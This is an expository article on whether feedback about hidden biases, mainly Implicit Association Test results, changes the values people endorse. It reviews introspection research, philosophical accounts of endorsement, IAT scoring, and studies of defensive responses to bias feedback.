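# Does showing people evidence of their hidden motives change which values they endorse?

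## Hidden motives, endorsed values and how a change is measured

A hidden motive is an influence on a person's judgment or conduct that the person does not notice or does not report. It can be an automatic preference for one ethnic group, a passing mood or a wish that some conclusion be true. An endorsed value is a general aim or standard, such as equality or security, that a person on reflection says should guide them. Psychologists have looked for ways to detect hidden motives for more than fifty years, and in some experiments they have shown people evidence of their own. How people respond depends partly on their honesty and self-control, but it can also involve their values, because someone who finds that a motive conflicts with a value can give up either the motive or the value.

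### One teacher and six responses

A middle school teacher in Italy might rank fairness first among her values and still get a test result that indicates an automatic preference against immigrant pupils. The computer test times her as she sorts names such as Fatima and Francesca along with words such as "smart" and "lazy". In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues used this test in a field experiment with Italian teachers, about 70 percent of whom showed a "moderate to severe" negative association with immigrant names.

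Her case contains four separate things. The automatic association is a possible motive. It becomes an actual one only if it influences her marking, which the test does not measure. Her explicit attitude is how much she says she likes or dislikes immigrant pupils, and it may well be positive. Fairness is her value, and the grades she gives are her conduct. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, explains that psychologists distinguish attitudes from values because an attitude is a judgment about a specific object, while a value is abstract and applies across situations. The teacher's attitude toward immigrant pupils could therefore improve or worsen while she continues to rank fairness first.

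She has six possible responses to the result.

| Response | What the teacher does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Disputes the result or the test | Nothing, except perhaps her opinion of such tests |
| Acknowledgement | Accepts that the preference operates in her, whether or not she approves of it | Her description of herself |
| Adoption | Concludes that she must dislike immigrant pupils after all, and says so | Her stated attitude or value, which moves towards the result |
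| Correction | Covers the names on essays before she marks them | Her conduct, while fairness stays first |
| Condoning | Admits the preference and holds that it is right to be moved by it | Possibly nothing |
| Value revision | Decides, because of the result, that fairness should matter less (or more) than she thought | The values she endorses, or their order |

Several of these responses can occur together. A teacher who covers the names or condones the preference has usually acknowledged it first. Rejection counts as defensive only when the teacher rejects the evidence because it is threatening. A teacher who objects that a single short test has a lot of measurement error is raising a reasonable doubt.

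The hardest distinction to draw is between adoption and value revision. If the teacher says, "I suppose fairness never did come first with me," she has adopted the result, because she is changing her account of what she already valued. If she says that fairness ought to count for less, she has revised the value itself. Her answers on a questionnaire would look the same in both cases. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, describe something similar in experiments on self-persuasion, where people argue for a position and come to believe it. These people "realise" that a value has a different priority for them than they had thought, and do not think they are changing their values.

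### Why people might not see their own motives

The teacher may be honest when she says that names never affect her marking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People asked why they liked a party will answer readily, but on this account they think of what makes people like parties and report a plausible cause, rather than remembering how their own liking arose.

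In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. In another study, participants watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, and insisted that these had made them like him less. The experiment showed that his coldness had instead made them find the accent irritating.

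The evidence for the second half of the theory, that people cite plausible causes instead, comes mainly from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a job application in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They then judged the applicant and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had read no application, guessed what effect such details would have. For judgments of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For liking, the readers' reports correlated −.31, and the outsiders did about as poorly. Readers and outsiders agreed closely throughout. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Critics later objected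 to the statistics and argued that a reanalysis of the experiment does show some access to the causes of one's judgments.

Nisbett and Wilson also list reservations in the 1977 paper. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And the studies show only that whatever access people have to their own mental processes fails to produce accurate reports seconds or minutes after the event, not that people could never be accurate. That weaker claim still means the teacher needs outside evidence.

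The psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson that when he explained his theory to people he had just experimented on, they typically found it very plausible and thought that many others had probably reasoned that way, "but not they themselves". Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that many effects of unnoticed influences would disappear if people knew of them, because people "would correct for such influences". This prediction assumes that people disapprove of an influence once they see it. That is a safe assumption when the influence is the position of stockings on a table, but it needs checking when the influence is a preference between groups or a wish to be right.

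### Endorsement, and where a value came from

Disapproving of an influence is an attitude towards one's own motives, and the usual vocabulary for such attitudes comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, as when someone wants to want to work. Frankfurt used "will" for the desire that produces action. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, describes a second-order volition as "a wanting that something be your will".

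Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes this addict as having two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and not to take it, and wanting the second to determine what he does. A "wanton" addict has the same two desires but no preference between them. The teacher resembles the unwilling addict if she wants fairness, and not the association with names, to determine her grades. If she condones the association, she is content to let it influence her grading.

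The fit is imperfect, though. An automatic association is not quite a desire, and the addict feels the pull of the drug, while the teacher may have felt nothing. Frankfurt wrote, in a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, that a person who lacks freedom of the will feels its lack in the discrepancy between the will and the second-order volitions. An unnoticed motive gives no such feeling. So the teacher may have had no view about whether the association should move her until someone showed it to her, and an experimenter who asks for her view may be watching her form it.

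Frankfurt's account concerns what a person wants to be moved by, and people can want to be moved by foolish things. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a stricter test, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant facts and with logic, and the desire is rational if it survives. Brandt took the mechanism from the psychology of conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something neutral because it has accompanied something pleasant or painful, and the feeling then spreads to similar things. Suppose a pupil from abroad made a teacher's first year miserable, and she now feels uneasy about every foreign name on the register. Attending carefully to how the other pupils differ from that one should shrink her aversion. If it does, the aversion fails Brandt's test and is irrational.

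The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this confuses an associative process with deliberation, and that the procedure therefore separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones without showing which are rational. The objection has force, because a desire might outlast every fact simply because the conditioning was strong. A good value might also fail to survive. The teacher, for example, could dwell so vividly on how little fairness has ever earned her that she stops caring about it. An experiment on feedback can likewise establish whether a value survives the information, but not whether it deserved to.

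Learning what caused a value may or may not be a reason to give it up. Suppose the teacher prizes strict marking, and discovers that she does so because the only teacher who ever encouraged her was strict. Every value has some cause, and strict marking could still be good for pupils. But if her strictness depends on a false belief that immigrant pupils cheat more, the value has lost its support. In a harder, intermediate case, she learns that she would have favoured strict marking whatever it did for pupils, because it keeps down the grades of children she is uneasy with. Strict marking may still be good, but her conviction that it is good is no longer much evidence either way, so she has a reason to reconsider it. Someone who keeps a value after learning its cause is therefore not necessarily in denial.

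### How the Implicit Association Test works

The teacher's result came from an Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task that infers automatic associations from how fast people pair groups with good and bad words. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard procedure and the scoring that most researchers now use. The task has seven blocks and two response keys. Fitted to the teacher's case, it runs as follows:

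1. She sorts names, native on the left key and immigrant on the right (20 trials).
2. She sorts words, good on the left and bad on the right (20 trials).
3. She does both at once: native names and good words share the left key, immigrant names and bad words the right (20 practice trials).
4. She repeats the combined task (40 test trials).
5. The names swap keys, and she practises the new arrangement (20 trials).
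6. Immigrant names now share a key with good words, and native names with bad words (20 practice trials).
7. She repeats this new combination (40 test trials).

Half the participants do the two combinations in the opposite order. If the teacher associates immigrant names with bad words, she should respond more slowly when those names share a key with good words.

The score, D, puts that slowing on a common scale:

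D = (mean time with "immigrant + good" − mean time with "immigrant + bad") ÷ standard deviation of all trials in both blocks

Suppose she averages 900 milliseconds when immigrant names share a key with good words and 700 when they share one with bad words, and that her times across all these trials have a standard deviation of 400. Then D = (900 − 700) ÷ 400 = 0.5. Alesina and colleagues describe the conventional labels. The negative association counts as absent below 0.15, "slight" from 0.15 to 0.35, and "moderate to severe" above 0.35. Researchers who separate "moderate" from "strong" put the line at 0.65, according to *IAT SCORE CUTOFF*, a thread on a test-software forum, so her score is "moderate".

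D divides the gap by the person's standard deviation because slow responders produce bigger gaps whatever their associations. A gap of 200 milliseconds gives a D of 0.8, a "strong" preference, in someone with a deviation of 250, but 0.33, a "slight" one, in someone with a deviation of 600. In data on the American presidential election of 2000, Greenwald and colleagues compared the fastest and slowest twentieths of the strong supporters of Bush or Gore. When they used the raw difference between means, the slowest group appeared to prefer its candidate almost six times as strongly as the fastest. With D, the ratio fell to 1.4.

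D resembles Cohen's *d*, the usual measure of effect size, but its denominator is calculated from all the trials together, regardless of block. The gap between the blocks therefore adds to the spread and makes D slightly smaller than *d* (in the example, *d* would be about 0.52). In practice, researchers also discard trials longer than ten seconds, leave out anyone who answers more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, and replace the time of each wrong answer with the block's average plus a penalty, often 600 milliseconds. They compute one quotient from the two practice blocks and another from the two test blocks, then average them.

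"Moderate" is thus a statistical convention about sorting speed and does not mean a moderate amount of prejudice or unfair marking. Project Implicit's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on the website where the public can take the test, describes the biases the test looks for as "not necessarily personally endorsed" and says they may contradict what a person consciously believes. Whether people are unaware of these biases is disputed. How closely scores match what people report depends on the topic. In the data of Greenwald and colleagues, D correlated about .79 with stated preferences between Bush and Gore, .36 with stated preferences about race and only .17 with those about age. Ratliff and Smith (2024) observe that people report the same biases the test finds, but in considerably weaker form.

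People who have taken an IAT before tend to score closer to zero, which affects any study that gives the test twice. The improved scoring reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If the teacher's D score drops from 0.5 to 0.35 a month after her feedback, practice alone might be the reason.

### How researchers measure values

Researchers ask the teacher what she thinks should guide her, because an IAT score doesn't measure that. Asking works better for values than for motives, because a value, as the term is used here, is something a person endorses on reflection. However, people seldom reflect on their values.

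Milton Rokeach, whose work in the 1960s and 1970s shaped the field, proposed that everyone holds the same 36 values and differs only in how they order them. Eighteen are "terminal" values, or desirable end states, such as self-respect and pleasure. The other eighteen are "instrumental" values, or preferable ways of behaving, such as courage and politeness. In his questionnaire, people rank each set of eighteen, so if equality rises from ninth place to fourth, five other values must each drop a place, even if the person cares about them as much as before.

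Shalom Schwartz built on Rokeach's work but allowed two values to matter equally. His theory groups values into a smaller number of basic kinds, including security, power, hedonism and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. His portrait questionnaire avoids abstract words. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone who thinks it important that everyone is treated equally, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Some people see themselves in every portrait, so researchers usually subtract a respondent's average rating from each score to show how much each value matters relative to the others. The resulting scores are called a value profile.

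The circle provides a check on any apparent change. Steinert reports that when one value becomes more important to someone, neighbouring values tend to rise with it and opposite values tend to fall, so a rise on one item alone is weaker evidence of change. If feedback had really made the teacher more attached to tradition, her score for security should also have risen and her score for hedonism should have fallen.

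Bardi and Goodwin count a value as changed when a person rates or ranks it differently on a questionnaire, even if the change is temporary. This definition is convenient but too broad to identify value revision. They cite an experiment in which Chinese participants fluent in English gave individualistic values higher priority when they filled in the questionnaire in English than when they did so in Chinese. Those who answered in English are unlikely to have reconsidered how to live. The language had presumably brought individualistic ideas to mind, and feedback about bias might likewise bring equality to mind.

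### What a study needs to answer the question

If a hundred teachers rank their values, take the IAT, read their results and then rank equality higher than before, the feedback may not have caused the change. Research that Bardi and Goodwin review found that asking people to write down reasons for their values can change how important they rate them, probably because most people have never examined them. Spending ten minutes sorting immigrant names into good and bad also gives teachers reason to think about equality, whatever their score. A good study therefore needs a control group that takes the same test and fills in the same questionnaires but gets no result. Where withholding results seems unfair, researchers can delay them, as Alesina and colleagues did when they told half their schools only after the end-of-semester grades were in. Researchers can also give another group false feedback,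 an invented result presented as the person's own, to further separate the effect of hearing a result from the effect of its being true.

Asking the teachers whether the feedback changed their values can't replace the control group or a measurement beforehand, because a teacher could change her values and sincerely deny it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman had a well-prepared student argue high school pupils out of their views on busing children between districts to integrate schools. Most of those who had supported busing ended up against it. When the experimenters asked them to recall their original opinions, and warned that they would check, these pupils remembered having been against it, on average, from the start. None reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

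The study also has to measure both values and attitudes. If researchers ask only how warmly teachers feel towards immigrants, they will detect adoption but miss value revision, or confuse the two. A teacher who reports cooler feelings after the feedback may still put fairness first and be dismayed at herself. To detect correction, researchers also need to measure conduct, such as grading. They cannot tell from a ranking alone whether a teacher thinks fairness should matter less or thinks it never mattered much to her, so it helps to ask directly whether the motive *ought* to influence her.

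Finally, researchers need to measure the values again after a delay. A questionnaire that the teacher fills in five minutes after her result may record little more than embarrassment, or a wish to look fair to the experimenter. Bardi and Goodwin expect the effect of a single challenge to fade in most cases, since people stop thinking about their values and go back to the old ones. Finnish students gave more weight to security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, but Steinert notes that the shift was brief. Effects can last longer, though. In one experiment that Steinert describes, self-persuasion exercises raised the importance participants gave to benevolence for up to a month.

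## Rejecting the evidence

A person who dismisses an unwelcome IAT result has no reason to reconsider their motives or values. Psychologists usually call this response "defensiveness" and measure it by asking people how much they believe the test. Much of the disagreement about these studies arises because an egalitarian who can't bear the result and a statistician who worries about measurement error would get the same score.

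Some people reject the evidence before seeing it. *Caught in the Middle* (Howell, Gaither and Ratliff, 2015) describes an earlier study in which White participants often declined to receive their test results when they believed the results might show an unconscious preference for White people.

### Reactions on the Project Implicit website

Howell and colleagues analysed data from 1,129,991 volunteers who took the race IAT on the Project Implicit website between September 2006 and December 2012. About 929,000 described themselves as White, 181,000 as Black and 20,000 as both. Each volunteer rated their preference on a seven-point scale, from strongly preferring Black people to strongly preferring White people. The website then reported the IAT result in the same seven categories, so the researchers could subtract one from the other. For example, a volunteer who claimed no preference (4) but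 whose IAT result showed a "moderate" preference for White people (6) had a gap of two points.

After seeing the result, visitors rated their agreement, from 1 to 4, with three statements: that the test reflects nothing about their thoughts or feelings, that the score captures something important about them whether they like it or not, and that it reflects something about their automatic thoughts and feelings. Howell and colleagues reverse-scored the last two and averaged all three ratings to get a defensiveness score.

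Average rejection scores were 2.31 for White visitors, 2.33 for biracial visitors and 2.38 for Black visitors. All three are below the scale's midpoint of 2.5, so the average visitor in each group leaned slightly towards accepting the result. The paper's conclusion that people are "generally defensive" refers to the finding that rejection grew with the gap between the result and the person's own description. Among White visitors, the partial correlation between the size of the gap and rejection was .16 when the result was more pro-White than the self-report and .06 when it was more pro-Black. The figures for Black visitors were .13 and .06. Biracial visitors became more sceptical at about the same rate as the gap grew in either direction. These effects are small, with the size and direction of the gap together explaining 6 percent of the variation in rejection among White visitors and 3 percent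 among Black visitors.

In *Defensive Responding to IAT Feedback* (2017), Howell's group again reported that people rejected the result most when it differed from their stated attitude. The study used 219,426 archived responses and an online experiment with 1,225 people. *Less Biased yet More Defensive* (Vitriol, O'Shea and Calanchini, 2023) lists other groups that earlier studies found especially defensive, including people who consider themselves less prejudiced than others and people who seldom notice bias in themselves.

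Howell and colleagues think the gap matters because the result threatens people's picture of themselves. White visitors want to avoid appearing racist, many Black visitors value a preference for their own group, and biracial visitors may identify with both groups and want to favour neither. Another explanation predicts much the same thing. A visitor has known her own feelings for decades but has spent only about ten minutes sorting faces and words, so the further the result is from those feelings, the more likely it seems to her that the test went wrong. She could reason this way without feeling threatened. The website data can't separate the two explanations, and because every visitor in the analysis received a result, there is no comparison group that didn't.

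### What an invented result does

In four online experiments reported in *Reducing defensive responding to implicit bias feedback*, Vitriol and Moskowitz (2021) gave White Americans the race IAT but ignored their scores and assigned results at random. Some participants were told they were biased, some read a short text about bias being common and controllable before being told the same, and, in all but the first experiment, some got no result. Everyone then rated how credible, objective, valid and useful the test was, and the researchers reversed the ratings so that 7 meant complete rejection.

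| Experiment | No result | Biased result | Biased result after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not included) | 5.03 | 4.74 |
| 2 | 3.82 | 5.18 | 4.29 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 5.37 | 5.01 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 5.31 | 4.88 |

Across the experiments, a biased result raised rejection by 0.79 standard deviations, a large effect for social psychology. The first two experiments used deliberately harsh feedback that exaggerated both the bias and the test's scientific standing. The last two used the ordinary sentence about a "moderate automatic preference", and people still thought less of the test after reading it.

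In Vitriol and Moskowitz's second experiment, being told they had a preference led participants to dismiss the result, and this effect did not depend on their real IAT scores or their stated racial resentment. However, a single IAT score is a noisy measure, so this check could easily have missed a real difference. In the third experiment, participants had an average D of 0.41, which falls in the "moderate" range, so the invented label matched the one that the test would have given a typical participant.

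Rothman, Vitriol and Moskowitz (2022), in *Internal conflict and prejudice-regulation*, gave 507 White Americans either an invented test result saying they were biased or no result. They then asked 13 questions about "bias awareness", which give some idea of whether people acknowledged bias. One asked how likely it was that their unconscious beliefs were unfavourable to racial minorities. With all scales converted to run from 0 to 1, a biased result raised rejection of the test by about 0.32 for a person of average mood but raised awareness by only 0.02. The statistical model splits that 0.02 into a direct gain of 0.12 and a loss of 0.10 through rejection. If the model is right, the result would have made people noticeably more aware of bias had it not also turned them against the test. But the model assumes that rejecting the test lowers awareness, and it could as well be that people who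 don't believe they are biased conclude that the test must be poor.

None of this shows how the feedback affected people's values. In their second experiment, Vitriol and Moskowitz measured support for social hierarchy and personal motivation to be unprejudiced, which are close to values. They measured both before the IAT, as statistical controls, and report no second measurement after the feedback. They nevertheless conclude in the abstract that gentler feedback can motivate "commitment to egalitarian values". Vitriol and colleagues later credited the same work with reducing endorsement of negative racial stereotypes and increasing commitment to egalitarian goals, but the main text of the 2021 article reports neither result.

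### When doubt is reasonable

*Interpreting discrepancies between Self-Perceptions and IAT scores* (2022), a post on psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, argues against calling these people defensive. Schimmack says that researchers who do so must assume that one IAT tells them more about visitors' attitudes than the visitors know themselves. He compares these researchers to a psychoanalyst who claims to know what a patient's dream really means.

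His first reason for doubt is that people's scores change when they retake the test. He puts the correlation between people's first and second scores on the race IAT at between .2 and .5. Even at .5, he writes, someone who scores above average has only a 75 percent chance of doing so again. That figure comes from a rule of thumb. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent if the two scores were unrelated.

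The consequences for one person are easy to calculate. Take a White visitor who scores 0.5, the "moderate" score of the Italian teacher in the earlier example. The standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a single score and the average that she would get over many tests, is

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

where SD is the spread of scores between people and r is the retest correlation. Howell and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.41 among White visitors. With r at .5, the most favourable of Schimmack's figures, the error is 0.41 × √0.5 = 0.29. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times that distance on either side, or ±0.57, and so runs from −0.07 to 1.07. It includes "no preference", "slight", "moderate" and "strong". With r at .2, the interval widens to ±0.72.

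This calculation makes the test look a little worse than it is because it ignores what is known about other people. The average White visitor scored 0.41, so a score of 0.5 is unremarkable and probably not a fluke. If we include the group average, and again assume a bell curve and a correlation of .5, the best estimate of her long-run average is 0.46, with about a 93 percent chance that it lies above 0.15, where the "slight" label begins. The website would probably be right to tell her that she has some preference as the test measures it. However, anyone who knew only that she was a White visitor could have put the chance at 82 percent before she took the test. Her own ten minutes of sorting added rather little, and if she took the test again, she would have only about one chance in three of getting "moderate".

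Schimmack's second reason concerns the zero point. The scoring assumes that a person with neutral attitudes gets a D of zero, which several critics have disputed. If neutral people in fact score 0.2, perhaps because of the faces or words used, the website would tell many of them that they slightly prefer White people. Visitors of every race would tend to get results more pro-White than their real attitudes, and those with the largest errors would have the most reason to reject them. The website data roughly fit this pattern. Between 55 and 63 percent of visitors in each racial group got a result more pro-White than their self-report, and among both White and Black visitors, rejection was highest when the gap in that direction was large. Retesting wouldn't help, since a wrong zero point shifts every score by the same amount.

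Schimmack also doubts that people have a separate set of implicit attitudes that could differ from the ones they report. Ratliff and Smith, who defend the test, reply in a passage quoted by Replication Index that such arguments are "difficult to reconcile with many people's surprise and even resistance" when they see evidence of their own bias. This reply is weak because people would also be surprised by a wrong result. Vitriol and Moskowitz's participants put up plenty of resistance to results that the experimenters had made up.

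Project Implicit has given visitors more warning than Replication Index suggests. Vitriol and colleagues reproduce the text that accompanied results in 2013, which explained that scores "may fluctuate and should not be used to make important decisions", and that tiredness or the choice of words and images could affect them. It did not say by how much. The warning makes the defensiveness questions look rather odd, because a visitor who takes it seriously, and so denies that her score captures something important about her, is scored as more defensive.

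### Separating threat from doubt

Reasonable doubt about a test should not depend on whether the result is flattering. Mendonça, Mata and Vohs (2019), in *Self-Other Asymmetries in the Perceived Validity of the Implicit Association Test*, used this idea in six experiments. In the second, 74 people took the race IAT and read an invented result. It showed either strong or weak prejudice, and it described either their own score or what other people's scores usually reveal. They then rated from 1 to 7 how well the test measures true prejudice:

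| Invented result | About oneself | About other people |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to strong prejudice | 2.25 | 4.53 |
| Low or no prejudice | 5.40 | 3.24 |

Half of this pattern is statistically defensible. An average over many people is much more reliable than one person's score, so someone could sensibly believe that the test reveals prejudice in others generally while doubting her own result. But the same reasoning should have made participants doubt favourable results about themselves, yet they trusted these more than favourable results about other people.

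Perhaps they knew themselves to be fair and expected less of others. The sixth experiment tested this possibility. Participants first rated either their own attitude towards Black people or other people's on a nine-point scale. The computer then reported a result two points more negative or two points more positive than their rating. Someone who called her attitude "moderately positive" might learn that it was "neither positive nor negative" or "extremely positive". Both results differ from her expectation by the same amount, so if people judged the test by whether it agreed with what they already believed, they should have distrusted both equally.

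People whose own result was better than expected rated the test's validity at 5.18 out of 9, and people whose result was worse than expected rated it at 3.32, a difference of about one standard deviation. When the results concerned other people, the ratings were 4.66 and 4.42. One flaw in the design favored the researchers' hypothesis. The unpleasant surprises averaged almost 2 points and the pleasant ones only about 1.5, because many participants had already placed themselves near the top of the scale, where the computer could not add two full points. Mendonça and colleagues report that the pattern remained when they left those participants out.

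In another experiment in the series, the invented results concerned attitudes to either Black people or racists. Most people would not want to learn that they like racists, so for that group the favourable result was a negative attitude. Participants' judgments of the test again depended on which result was desirable. The contrast between oneself and others was less consistent. It was significant only for favourable results in the fifth experiment and only for unfavourable ones in the sixth. When the researchers combined the experiments, they found no sign that the contrast depended on people's real IAT scores or stated attitudes.

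Schimmack's objection does not undermine this finding, because neither a noisy test nor a misplaced zero explains why people believe the test when their results are flattering. Some rejection of IAT results is therefore motivated. The objection is much stronger against the correlation between gaps and rejection in the website data, because doubt about the test could produce that correlation even if nobody felt threatened. The objection applies in part to the experiments with invented results. They show that bad news lowers people's opinion of the test, but people who know something about their own attitudes may have good reason to lower it. No study of groups can establish that a particular person who says "I don't believe this" is protecting herself.

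### What makes people less likely to reject a result

Vitriol and Moskowitz gave some participants a text to read before the bad news. To reduce the moral threat, it said that unconscious bias is extremely common, even among people who support racial equality and scientists who study discrimination, and that it comes from the social environment, not deep-rooted hatred. The text also said that people who become aware of their bias can control it. Across the four experiments, participants who read the text rejected the result 0.27 standard deviations less than those who did not, but they still rejected the test 0.38 standard deviations more than people who had received no result.

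Vitriol and Moskowitz tried to find out which half of the message reduced rejection of the evidence. In the third experiment, each half alone seemed to reduce it slightly, although the effect of the half about control was not statistically significant. In the fourth, only the complete message had a clear effect. The sample was too small to answer the question, as they acknowledge.

The question matters because the two halves have different implications. Telling people that most others have a bias makes the result less shameful, but it also gives them more reason to believe a test that finds the bias in them. Some of the drop in rejection may therefore be ordinary reasoning from new information. Telling people that they can control a bias gives them no such reason, so a clear effect of that half alone would have been better evidence that threat causes the rejection.

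Six months after the first two experiments, Vitriol and Moskowitz contacted the 648 participants who had received a result indicating bias, with or without the text, and 183 answered. Those who had read the text scored higher on bias awareness, 4.00 against 3.56 on a seven-point scale, but the difference in rejection had faded and was no longer significant. Both groups had learned at the end of the original session that their results were invented, so belief in a personal score is unlikely to explain the lasting difference in awareness. Participants may instead have remembered the text's description of unconscious bias as almost universal, since the awareness questions ask about bias in people generally as well as in oneself.

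Vitriol and Moskowitz discuss the risk that people who hear that bias is a normal part of human thinking may conclude that it is acceptable. A gentle message would then lead them to condone their bias instead of rejecting the evidence of it. Vitriol and Moskowitz tried to prevent this by stressing control in their text. But the awareness scale measures whether people think they are biased and that their bias leads to unfair treatment, and someone could agree with both and still find the bias acceptable.

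A similar technique is to attribute the result to something outside the person. Mendonça and colleagues cite a study by Hillard, Ryan and Gervais in which people were less defensive when the explanation of their score included outside factors, such as knowledge of the surrounding culture, as well as their personal beliefs. This too changes what the result means. People can more easily admit that they absorbed a stereotype from films than that they believe it, but they are also admitting less.

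Rothman and colleagues looked at the state of the person receiving the result instead of its wording. They proposed that people who feel positive and negative emotions at once think more flexibly and so take criticism better. From ratings of positive emotion (P) and negative emotion (N), each from 1 to 7, they calculated

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

A person who rates both positive and negative emotion at 4 gets an ambivalence score of 4. A person who rates positive emotion at 7 and negative emotion at 1 has the same average but scores −2, because the two ratings are far apart. A biased result raised rejection by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people low in ambivalence, and by 0.25 among people high in ambivalence.

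The experimenters did not create these moods, and they measured them after the feedback. "Guilty" was one of the negative emotions on the list, and a participant might well have felt guilty because she believed the result, which would produce the same correlation with cause and effect reversed. The finding is also statistically fragile. When Rothman and colleagues tested positive emotion, negative emotion and ambivalence together as predictors of who reacted to the feedback, none of the three had a significant effect. In a separate analysis of the people who got a biased result, negative emotion predicted lower rejection almost as well as ambivalence did. Plain discomfort may account for much of the effect that the theory attributes to mixed feelings.

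Psychologists have also recommended self-affirmation, in which people think about something they value in another part of life before they face a threat, so that less of their self-respect depends on the outcome. Howell and colleagues suggest it for people who teach with the IAT. The Association for Psychological Science's *Admitting You Have a Problem* (2017), the programme of a session at its convention, lists it among strategies that may reduce defensiveness and help people acknowledge their biases. Unlike reassuring texts, affirmation need not mention the test or how common bias is, so if it lowered rejection, researchers could rule out new information about the result as the reason.

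### Rejection and control over bias

The same IAT score can come from a strong association that a person partly restrains or from a weak one that she lets through. This may be why studies have found no consistent relationship between D and rejection. Vitriol and colleagues tried to separate the two using the "Quad model", which estimates four processes from the pattern of correct and incorrect responses. Imagine a trial on which a Black face appears while "Black" and "good" share a key:

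1. The face may *activate* a negative association, which pulls the person towards the "bad" key.
2. She may *detect* the correct answer, which is the other key.
3. If both happen, the two conflict, and she may *overcome* the association and press the right key.
4. If neither happens, she *guesses*.

The third process is the model's measure of control. Vitriol and colleagues applied the model to two random samples of 4,000 White Americans who had taken the test on Project Implicit in 2013 and received a result showing some preference for White people. D was unrelated to defensiveness in both samples, but people with weaker control rejected the result more, with correlations of −.15 in the first sample and −.24 in the second. People with weaker biased associations also rejected it more, although these correlations were smaller, between −.05 and −.16. This second finding fits reasonable doubt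 quite well, because a person whose associations really are weak has more reason to think the test misjudged her.

They then analysed an experiment with 547 White visitors to the same website, all of whom had scores in the biased range. Half rated the test before seeing their result and half afterwards. Seeing the result increased rejection by 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, among people with weak control, and by 0.05 among people with strong control. Among people who had not yet seen their result, control and rejection were unrelated. The link with weak associations did not reappear. Rothman and colleagues found much larger increases, of 0.25 to 0.39, with harsh, invented feedback, but these visitors had chosen to take the test and their results came with Project Implicit's warnings.

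Vitriol and colleagues suggest that people become defensive when they try to control their bias and learn that they have failed, and they recommend teaching people that control is possible. If they are right, the people who most need to correct their conduct are the most likely to reject the evidence. The support for this is indirect, because control here means avoiding certain errors in a sorting task. Visitors in the two large samples got about 7 percent of their responses wrong, or eight or nine errors each, which is little data for estimating four processes. Someone who kept hitting the wrong key may also have noticed and blamed her result on clumsiness.

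## Admitting the bias

People can slow down on half of an IAT and still see no bias to admit. In *Taking a Look Underground* (2001), Margo Monteith, Corrine Voils and Leslie Ashburn-Nardo asked people who had taken a race IAT what they had noticed about their performance. About 64 percent had noticed that it was uneven, but only 37 percent of those attributed this to race, or roughly 24 percent of everyone who took the test.

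The rest were not necessarily fooling themselves. After sixty trials with one arrangement of the keys, a person may well stumble when it changes, whatever her attitudes, which is why researchers reverse the order for half the participants. "I'd got used to it the other way round" is a sensible explanation and may be partly true. To acknowledge a bias, she has to notice that her key presses were slow and interpret this as bias, and slow key presses are easy to interpret in other ways.

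### Predicting a score instead of receiving one

In six studies, Hahn and Gawronski (2019), in *Facing one's implicit biases*, had participants look at pictures of people from various minority groups and use their feelings to predict how they would respond to them on future IATs. The researchers also examined the effects of merely completing IATs and of receiving feedback on performance.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Effect of predicting one's scores |
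|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Stated preferences between groups | Preferences became more biased, and closer to the IAT scores |
| 4 | Admitting to being racially biased | Admissions rose among people with strong non-prejudicial goals, but not among people with weak ones |
| 5 | Admitting to being racially biased | Admissions rose |
| 6 | Admitting to being racially biased | Admissions rose, and instructions to attend to one's spontaneous reactions raised them just as much |

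In all six studies, predicting had these effects even when participants never went on to take an IAT, and so had no outside evidence about themselves. Completing the tests and getting feedback did provide such evidence, but the effects were less reliable and varied across studies and measures.

One likely reason is that people can't dismiss a forecast they have just written as easily as a test result. In the studies of defensiveness, those who dismissed their results could object to the test. Study 6 suggests a simpler reason. To forecast her score, a participant has to look at a photograph and notice what she feels. If an instruction to notice her feelings works equally well, the forecasting itself may contribute little. Equal effects in one study don't prove that the two procedures work in the same way, but attention to feelings would explain both.

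The effect extends beyond liking and disliking to stereotypes. In a laboratory study reported in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022), participants accurately predicted their scores on five IATs about gender stereotypes. Here too, making the predictions led them to acknowledge bias.

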